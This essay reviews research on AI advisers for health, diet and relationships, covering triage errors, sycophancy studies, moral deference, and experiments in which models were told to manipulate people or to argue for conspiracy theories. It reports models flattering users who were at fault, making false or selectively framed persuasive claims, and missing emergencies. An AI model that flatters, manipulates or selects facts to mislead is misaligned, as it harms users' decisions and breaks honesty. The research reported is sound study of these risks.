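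In those failures, ChatGPT Health advised patients to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Some versions of the cases mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, as often happens with real patients. In borderline cases, this made ChatGPT Health much more likely to change its recommendation (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), mostly towards less urgent care.

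According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use because ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. That is a fair criticism of testing single responses to written cases. But OpenAI assumes that a conversation will produce better advice, and this needs testing too.

Other researchers found the opposite fault. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a study that gave 22 versions of ChatGPT the cases of 45 real patients, ten times each. The models often told people to see a doctor about complaints they could have treated at home, and accuracy had improved very little since GPT-4. It would explain both faults if the models tend to tell everybody to see a doctor fairly soon. That advice suits moderately urgent cases, but it is a nuisance for somebody with a strained ligament and could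 be fatal for somebody with ketoacidosis, who needs emergency care.

### Health: what people get from them

The best evidence on what happens when ordinary people use these models comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten situations, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

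The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
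| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models could name the right condition almost every time on their own, but people who used them ended up slightly worse informed than they would have been with a search engine.

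Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users left something important out of their opening message. Only seven of those users supplied it later. In clinical practice, drawing out this information is the doctor's job, because patients don't know which symptoms matter.

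The right condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 35% of participants put it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. Some of the advice was also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

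Many participants heard the right answer and didn't adopt it, so the problem was not too much deference. Telling them to defer more would not have helped either, because they would still have had to choose between a correct suggestion and one or two wrong ones.

Two other findings support this explanation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* reports on a study of several leading models, which were wrong 80% of the time when they had only the limited information available early in a case, but did well once the information was more complete. Trained users also get much more out of language models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know what to tell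 the model and can recognise a good suggestion.

The models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and newer ones are much better. OpenAI reports that on the original HealthBench, a test of realistic health conversations, GPT-4o scored 32.0 and o3, a 2025 model, scored 59.8. But better medical knowledge fixes only part of the problem, since the 2024 models already named the right condition 95% of the time when they were given the facts.

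A more promising change is to have the model ask the questions. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four either interviewed the user before suggesting any diagnosis or kept asking questions as they went along. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no significant difference whether they used a doctor's standard questions or chose their own.

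Breda and colleagues then gave 517 of the transcripts to doctors. The chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the correct one more often than the doctors' did (odds ratio 2.56). The doctors were working from a conversation they hadn't led and couldn't examine the patient, so this does not show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor. The researchers also took the correct diagnosis from participants' reports of what a clinician had told them.

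People seem willing to answer the questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that they valued being asked for more context even when it delayed the answer. Clinics have also started to try the approach. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they made corrections or additions in up to six of them. The researchers did not compare these patients with any others, and the results can't show whether patients would have been as safe without a doctor watching.

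Unlike Bean's study, none of these newer studies measured whether people made better decisions with AI than with a search engine. A trial in China enrolled 6,360 people to make that comparison. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives July 2025 as the completion date, and its results will bear directly on the question. For now, the premise about ability holds for a model that has all the facts, but it is unproven when a worried person asks the model for advice.

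### When there is no doctor

Raz's test compares the adviser with what the person would do otherwise, and many people would not otherwise see a doctor. *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) reports on a commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine, which argues that patients turn to chatbots more because the healthcare system is failing to provide access than because they like the technology. An adviser that misses half of all emergencies could still help someone who would have stayed at home in every emergency, although it would do serious harm to someone who would have gone to hospital.

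For people without a doctor, chatbots should be compared with Bean's control group, and the 2024 chatbots did no better than that group. Other kinds of AI tools may do better. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which a symptom-assessment platform left patients less uncertain and led them to use healthcare more appropriately.

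A person can also reasonably defer to a chatbot when it tells them to go to hospital but not when it tells them to stay at home. Following false reassurance can be fatal, while an unnecessary visit takes an afternoon. If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, staying at home is the better choice only when the chance of an emergency is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. The chatbot's reassurance therefore has to be right about 99% of the time to be worth following, but its warnings can be wrong most of the time and still deserve attention.

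### Diet

The best controlled studies of computer-generated dietary advice have tested purpose-built systems, with fairly encouraging results. In *Personalized Postprandial Glucose Response-Targeting Diet Versus Mediterranean Diet*, Ben-Yacov and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 225 adults with prediabetes (high blood sugar that is still below the diabetic range) to six months on either a standard Mediterranean diet or a diet based on an algorithm's predictions of how each meal would affect that person's blood sugar. Daily time with high blood sugar fell by 1.3 hours on the algorithm's diet and by 0.3 hours on the Mediterranean diet.

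Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) compared an AI-driven app with human coaching in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*. After a year, about 32% of each group had met the programme's goals for weight, exercise or blood sugar. This is a strong argument for the app for people who can't get a place with a human coach. But the app is not a general-purpose chatbot, and the evidence for chatbots is much more mixed.

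The best-known case of harm began with a question that a specialised diet app would not have answered. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

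Newspapers reported that dangerous advice from ChatGPT had put the man in hospital. *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) describes these reports as sensational. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors think that answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

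The case is weak evidence that people defer too much. The man had studied nutrition at college, read about the dangers of salt and decided to run an experiment on himself. The real mistake was the plan to eliminate chloride, which was his own. He seems to have asked the chatbot for one fact and used it in bad reasoning. He would probably have been safer if he had asked an AI to plan his whole diet and followed the plan without thinking. Asking a doctor would have been safer still, because a doctor would have wanted to know why he was asking.

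The case shows that a true statement can be dangerous advice, and that users have to supply the context themselves when a chatbot answers narrow questions without asking about their purpose. A single case can't show how common such accidents are.

Even an adviser that never made a mistake about nutrition could fail Raz's test on what to eat, because the reasons a person already has include much more than their health. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks for a diet, and the AI tells him to give up the salted fish his family has eaten every Sunday since his childhood. The AI may be right about how the fish affects his blood pressure. But if it ignores how much the Sunday meal matters to him, its plan will serve only some of his reasons. He may act better on all of them by eating the fish and cutting out salt on weekdays.

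He can therefore defer to the adviser about how the fish affects his risk of a stroke and still decide for himself how much risk the meal is worth. The adviser could apply his priorities if he stated them, but most people have never worked out how many Sundays of salted fish they would give up for a 1% lower chance of a stroke, and they tend to find out by facing the choice.

Raz's exception matters here too, though less than for marriage. Few people would mind if a computer chose their breakfast, but someone deciding whether to keep kosher or stop eating meat may care a great deal about making the decision themselves.

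### Relationships: what the models endorse

AI advisers are weakest on relationships, partly because they tend to take the user's side. The strongest evidence is from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers tested how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often than people did.

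Cheng and colleagues used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these. The third contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

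A quarrel is hard for any adviser to judge from one side of the story. Somebody who describes a fight with their sister will leave things out, often without realising it, and a friend who knew them both might ask about the money they borrowed last year. But the Reddit users also had only the poster's account and still found the poster at fault, so hearing one side doesn't explain why the models were so much more lenient.

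Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned them either a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, or one that disapproved.

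| After a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined quarrels | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

The effect is smaller in real conflicts, as one would expect when people know the whole history and have already made up their minds. On a seven-point scale, participants' belief that they were in the right shifted by about one point, and their willingness to make amends by half a point. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating.

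People also preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and, in both the imagined and the real conflicts, were more willing to ask it again. Many called the source "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, participants who were told that the reply came from a person thought more highly of it than those who believed it came from an AI, but flattery swayed both groups equally.

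The experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they compared flattery only with disapproval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them sorry. No one knew who was to blame in the 800 real conflicts, either. Some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

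Other studies have found that people rate AI's personal advice above advice from humans. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice compared the forum's most popular replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which was which. They ranked both models' replies above the most popular human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly higher than a New York Times ethics columnist's.

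These results conflict with Cheng's less than they appear to. The raters judged advice to strangers, so they weren't hoping to hear that they had behaved well. That makes them better judges than the people who received the flattery. But they rated how good the advice looked, and nobody tried it to see whether it worked. Self-discipline is also easier to advise on, since a person who can't get out of bed is seldom in a dispute with someone whose side the adviser hasn't heard.

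Kumar's study suggests that advice doesn't automatically improve as models do. Raters preferred GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. They seem to have liked the more flattering model. Developers can reduce flattery, as Anthropic did with its relationship training, but their models may get lower ratings as a result.

So the premise about ability is doubtful for quarrels, at least with the models these researchers tested. If an adviser sides with its user in half the cases where most people would not, the user would get better advice from strangers on the internet.

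### Taking moral views on trust

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be reasonable to take an AI's word about who was in the wrong, even if developers stopped it from flattering users and it became better than most people at judging such matters.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why deferring to others seems odder on moral questions than on factual ones. Nobody finds it odd to believe that a mushroom is poisonous because an expert says so. But it seems odd for someone who already has all the facts about farms and animals to believe that eating meat is wrong only because somebody else says so. If there are truths about right and wrong, and some people are better at finding them, it is hard to see why the two cases should differ.

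McGrath offered one explanation in a later paper, *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but have no independent way to check a moral expert. They can only compare the expert's verdicts with their own, and if their own were good enough for that, they would have less need of the expert. The same problem applies to AI. Cheng and colleagues could show that the models disagree with Reddit and with the paid participants they used as a second check, but the majority could be wrong about who behaved badly.

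In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills argues that people who defer on moral questions fail to gain understanding. She describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that it is wrong, and believes her. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so if she stops, she won't be acting on the reasons that make it wrong, and she won't be able to tell whether eating oysters is wrong too.

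A man who asks an AI whether he behaved badly towards his sister, and is told that he did, is in Eleanor's position. He may have learned something true, but to apologise properly he has to know what he is apologising for, and telling his sister that a chatbot called him unfair would not show that he does. On Hills's view, he should ask the AI for considerations rather than a verdict, and keep asking until he can see for himself what was unfair.

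Paulina Sliwa replied in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people rely on one another's moral judgement all the time and are right to. They ask a friend whether they were too harsh because they suspect that anger or self-interest has distorted their judgement. Sliwa argues that someone who takes the friend's word and then does the right thing deserves credit, because they cared enough about doing right to ask. She thinks cases like Eleanor's seem odd because they show that the person can't work out something they ought to be able to.

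This supports asking an AI about one's conduct, but counts against asking one that flatters the user. Consulting a friend helps because the friend doesn't share one's bias. An AI that adopts the user's view of a quarrel repeats the user's bias while appearing to give a second opinion.

David Enoch went further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) and argued that deferring is sometimes a duty. His example is a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, and whose friend has usually been right from the start. Enoch argues that when the next war comes, the man should defer to his friend even if his own view feels convincing. He owes it to the people who might die to reduce the risk that he is wrong, and it would be self-indulgent to put his own moral development ahead of their lives. Enoch grants that someone who defers lacks a valuable kind of understanding,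 but denies that gaining it justifies wronging anyone.

Enoch's argument also limits Raz's exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband may be such a matter, but judging whether one has wronged him is not, because a mistake would harm him too. A person who works out the answer alone because she values doing so is taking a risk with his interests.

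But the implications of Enoch's argument depend on the AI's verdict. If an AI tells a man that he treated his sister badly, and he apologises, the worst likely result is an unnecessary apology. If it tells him that he did nothing wrong, and he stays silent, any error harms his sister. The two verdicts also differ in reliability. In Cheng's study, the models sided with 51% of the people whom others had judged to be at fault. Suppose they also side with 90% of the people who are not at fault, and that half of all users are at fault. Then an approving verdict is right only about 64% of the time (90 out of 141), and a critical one about 83% (49 out of 59).

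Hills and Enoch would probably still disagree about what the man should do when the AI's verdict goes against him and he can't see why. Enoch would have him apologise now in case the AI is right, while Hills would point out that he can't yet say what he would be apologising for.

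## Whether people can check an adviser that argues well

Someone who can't see why an AI's verdict is right can ask for its reasons, but this helps only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones. The displacement argument assumes that people can't tell when the adviser is wrong. This would be true even of people who aren't gullible if the adviser argued about as well for wrong answers as for right ones and they had no other way to check.

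### Reasons, unverifiable claims and manipulation

Suppose a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot whether to buy a herbal supplement. The chatbot may point out that he has slept badly only since his baby was born, and that a supplement won't stop the baby crying. He can weigh this reason against what he already knows, so he is using his own judgement.

The chatbot may instead describe eight clinical trials he has never heard of, with the dose and result of each. He can judge whether the conclusion follows from these claims, but he has to take the claims on trust. He may still feel that he has thought the whole argument through.

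A chatbot might manipulate a man by telling him that an offer ends tonight, or by frightening him with talk of dementia. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. In rational persuasion, people change their minds only if the evidence holds up when they examine it. Citing eight trials the man has never heard of doesn't fit neatly into either category. Whether it is manipulation depends on whether the chatbot picked the trials fairly or to mislead him, and he may not notice the difference.

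Akbulut and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or health. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

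Using more manipulation did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, the version given manipulative instructions used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. However, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt.

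The model had the least effect on health choices. Participants chose between two fictitious supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. The manipulative version made more people switch supplements than the cards did, but neither version made people significantly more willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on this topic. The health cards, which contained supposed reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive, so it was harder for the model to outperform them.

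### What makes an AI persuasive

Harari expected an AI's influence to come largely from knowing its user well. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this in short debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The study also divided the questions into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them, for a total of twelve conditions.

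When GPT-4 had the personal information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side after the debate were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without it (95% confidence interval: 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 didn't have the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, which could easily be chance. The researchers originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07).

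A much larger study suggests that the amount of information in an argument matters more than tailoring it to the listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Personalisation moved opinions by only 0.43 extra points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

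The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, using an AI whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell when the researchers pushed the models to be more persuasive. For one version of GPT-4o, it was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimate that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

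The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of making so many claims. But the result also suggests that people responded to the number of claims and hardly at all to whether they were true, which is a bad sign for people's ability to check what an adviser tells them.

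The quantity of text also explains why AI now beats skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. After 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still led by 4.1 points. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead disappeared.

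In a further experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children. The AI in Maier and colleagues' lottery study had no such effect, but it was giving advice, not trying to raise money. So an AI adviser can be very persuasive but rarely show it until someone gives it a goal such as raising money.

Most of this evidence concerns politics, where people may care less about being right than they do when their own health is at stake. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* warns against applying effect sizes from political experiments to medical advice. The experiments show what AI can do, but they don't measure how far it would sway someone deciding about an operation.

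### True and false conclusions

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the strongest reason for optimism. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and their evidence for it, then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to that evidence. On a 100-point scale, their belief fell by 16.8 points more than a control group's in one study and 12.3 points more in another. The effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims they examined as true.

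*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand updated their dataset, *Data from* (2024), in September 2026, and the corrected data still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

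Related work suggests that the evidence itself changes people's minds. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) found in *Dialogues on Democracy* that AI conversations reduced false beliefs about election fraud, and that tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that AI conversations still reduce these beliefs when people think the AI is human.

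If people respond to evidence, true conclusions should have an advantage because more good evidence supports them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. The table gives the results for three versions of GPT-4o.

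| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims when arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard version | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

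On average, the first two versions were about as persuasive when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. People's opinions of the AI were not a reliable guide either, because people in these two experiments thought it made somewhat stronger arguments when it supported the theory.

Some of the results favoured accurate beliefs. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People who had come to believe a theory more strongly ended up more sceptical than they had been at the start after a second conversation corrected the false claims. They needed that correction because they hadn't found the errors themselves.

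Developers can help too. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to mislead by about two thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory without being told to be accurate, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was instructed to promote the theory. Three other leading models did promote the theories. Even when told to be accurate, GPT-4o still misled some people. It could do this by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so a user who checked each fact separately would have found little wrong.

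### Why wide knowledge makes checking harder

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias boasts that he has talked patients into taking medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that an orator would be better than a doctor at convincing a crowd about health. Socrates replies that this works only on a crowd that knows nothing about health.

Someone who knows little about health can often look up a single claim. To judge whether an adviser has chosen its claims fairly, they also need to know what it left out, which may require surveying the whole subject. An adviser with wide knowledge can do that, but the user can't. The more true claims an adviser knows, the more easily it can find some to support almost any conclusion. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that chatbots also merge conflicting sources into a single account, so users may never learn that the sources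 disagreed.

*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, discusses the same problem for people choosing between human experts. A layperson who hears two experts disagree usually can't assess their evidence directly, but can use indirect signs, such as the experts' qualifications, interests and track records, how well each answers the other's objections, and what other experts think.

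People who answer objections smoothly have usually studied the subject for years, so doing it well is a reasonable sign of competence, though some people are just good talkers. It is much weaker evidence of competence in a language model, because training rewards well-argued answers whether or not they are right.

Suppose a woman who wants to lose weight wonders whether to skip breakfast. If she asks a chatbot for the case for skipping it, the chatbot can tell her that in trials, people assigned to eat breakfast have tended to eat more calories over the day and weigh slightly more at the end. If she asks for the case against, it can tell her that people who eat breakfast are slimmer on average, that the body handles sugar better in the morning than in the evening, and that skipping breakfast can raise blood sugar after lunch in people with type 2 diabetes. Some research supports each of these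 claims, and either case could convince her if she heard it alone.

A chatbot's convincing case for skipping breakfast should change a user's mind only if the chatbot is more likely to make one when skipping is right than when it is wrong. Suppose it can make a convincing case for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If the user was 50% confident beforehand, hearing the case should raise that only to 51%, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51. A less skilled adviser might make a convincing case for 80% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. A convincing case from this adviser should raise the user's confidence to 73%, because the adviser can seldom make one for a wrong answer.

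This calculation applies when the user or someone else has chosen which side the chatbot argues. If she asks an open question, the side the chatbot picks is also evidence, and may be good evidence if the chatbot is usually right about nutrition. But then she is relying on its accuracy, which she can't judge from how well it argues.

She can still learn a lot by asking for both cases. They show her that the evidence conflicts, which a single answer might have hidden. If she asks why, she can learn that people who eat breakfast may be slimmer because they also tend to have other healthy habits, a problem that the trials avoid. The point about diabetes matters only if she has it. She can then check for herself whether skipping breakfast makes her eat more by bedtime. But she can't tell from the two cases which side the research favours overall, because the chatbot selected the evidence for both.

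### Other ways to check

The woman can also try each routine for a month and weigh herself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of feedback makes a big difference. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. One AI always argued for the right answer and another always for a wrong one. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people failed to notice that the inaccurate AI was always wrong.

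Jones and colleagues found that people start out trusting the AI and lose that trust only when they see it make mistakes. Many decisions about food, exercise and sleep provide some feedback within weeks, although weight and sleep also vary for other reasons. Decisions about a marriage provide very little feedback, and only after years. An adviser's good record on diet also isn't much evidence of good judgement about relationships.

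People can check an adviser's sources, but it is slow. At five minutes per claim, checking the 22 claims in a highly persuasive conversation would take almost two hours. Checking five at random is quicker, and if 30% of the claims are false, it has a better than 80% chance of catching at least one. This works well for the factual parts of a decision about marriage, such as what happens to a house after a divorce. It won't expose a misleading selection of true facts, and no source can confirm a prediction such as whether a particular man will become more patient.

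Most of Goldman's indirect signs also work better for health than for marriage. Tests of a chatbot's medical ability can partly serve the purpose of a doctor's qualifications. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a chatbot can tell who should marry whom. Users can still consider the interests behind the advice, such as whether the chatbot's developer earns more when they keep talking to it.

Warnings and training can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before people talked to a persuasive AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an exercise in which people played the part of a language model in training cut by 42% the odds that an AI would persuade them. But this helps only if people still accept good arguments. Someone who distrusts every AI argument about marriage would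 also ignore an AI's sound warning about a violent partner.

A second adviser helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time about a choice between two options. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree (0.64/0.68). If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 80%. Two chatbots that learned from similar text may share many of their mistakes. For a decision about marriage, a friend who has spent time with the couple is a better second adviser than another chatbot, because the friend has evidence that didn't come from the person asking.

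Before making a decision, users can also check whether an adviser gives consistent answers. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven language models in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched back and forth. Users have good reason to doubt an adviser that changes its answer without new evidence, although consistent answers may also be wrong.

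Checking for consistency is especially useful with advice about relationships, where chatbots tend to side with whoever is asking. If a woman asks a chatbot whether to marry her boyfriend, its picture of him will probably seem accurate to her even if she has been unfair, because it is based on what she said. Knowing him well may not help her notice the problem. She can test the chatbot by starting a new conversation and describing their last quarrel as he would, without revealing which of them she is. If it takes his side this time, she has learned that its verdict depends on who tells the story, but not whether she should marry him.

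## Whether judgement weakens when it is not used

Checking an adviser takes judgement. For example, a woman who tests its advice by retelling a quarrel from her boyfriend's side has to imagine how the quarrel looked to him. The displacement argument assumes that people get worse at this kind of judgement when they stop practising it.

Plato made the first such argument, about writing. In his dialogue *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus of Egypt as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop practising their memory, and that they will seem wise without being so.

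Thamus was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few people can now recite an epic poem. The usual reply is that the loss was worth it, because people who don't have to remember everything can put more effort into other thinking. Some experiments support this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that handing a mental task to an outside aid can improve people's memory for new material.

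The reply works less well when people hand over the thinking itself. Someone who writes down a recipe doesn't have to remember it, so she can think about whether her guests will like the dish. If she leaves that to a chatbot too, she benefits only by using the time to think about something else that matters.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose a woman was once good at telling from a message whether a friend was upset, but now asks a chatbot every time. She may have lost the skill, so that she would misread messages without the chatbot even if she tried hard. She may have kept the skill but stopped using it, in which case she would do as well as ever without the chatbot. Or she may still read messages well but no longer trust her reading. Her teenage son, who has always asked a chatbot, may never have learned the skill.

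Researchers call the loss of an existing skill deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes how it can happen gradually, without people noticing. Each decision to hand over a task may be reasonable, but together these decisions weaken the skill.

The claim that judgement weakens when it is not used is about ability, so the only direct evidence comes from tests of people working without the AI. How hard people think while using an AI is much weaker evidence, because someone who uses a calculator for long division may still be able to do it by hand. People's reports of their own skills are weaker still, because people often misjudge how skilled they are.

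### Doctors who worked without AI

The best-known evidence that people lose an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the rest in the three months after, when the doctors used it on some days but not others. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

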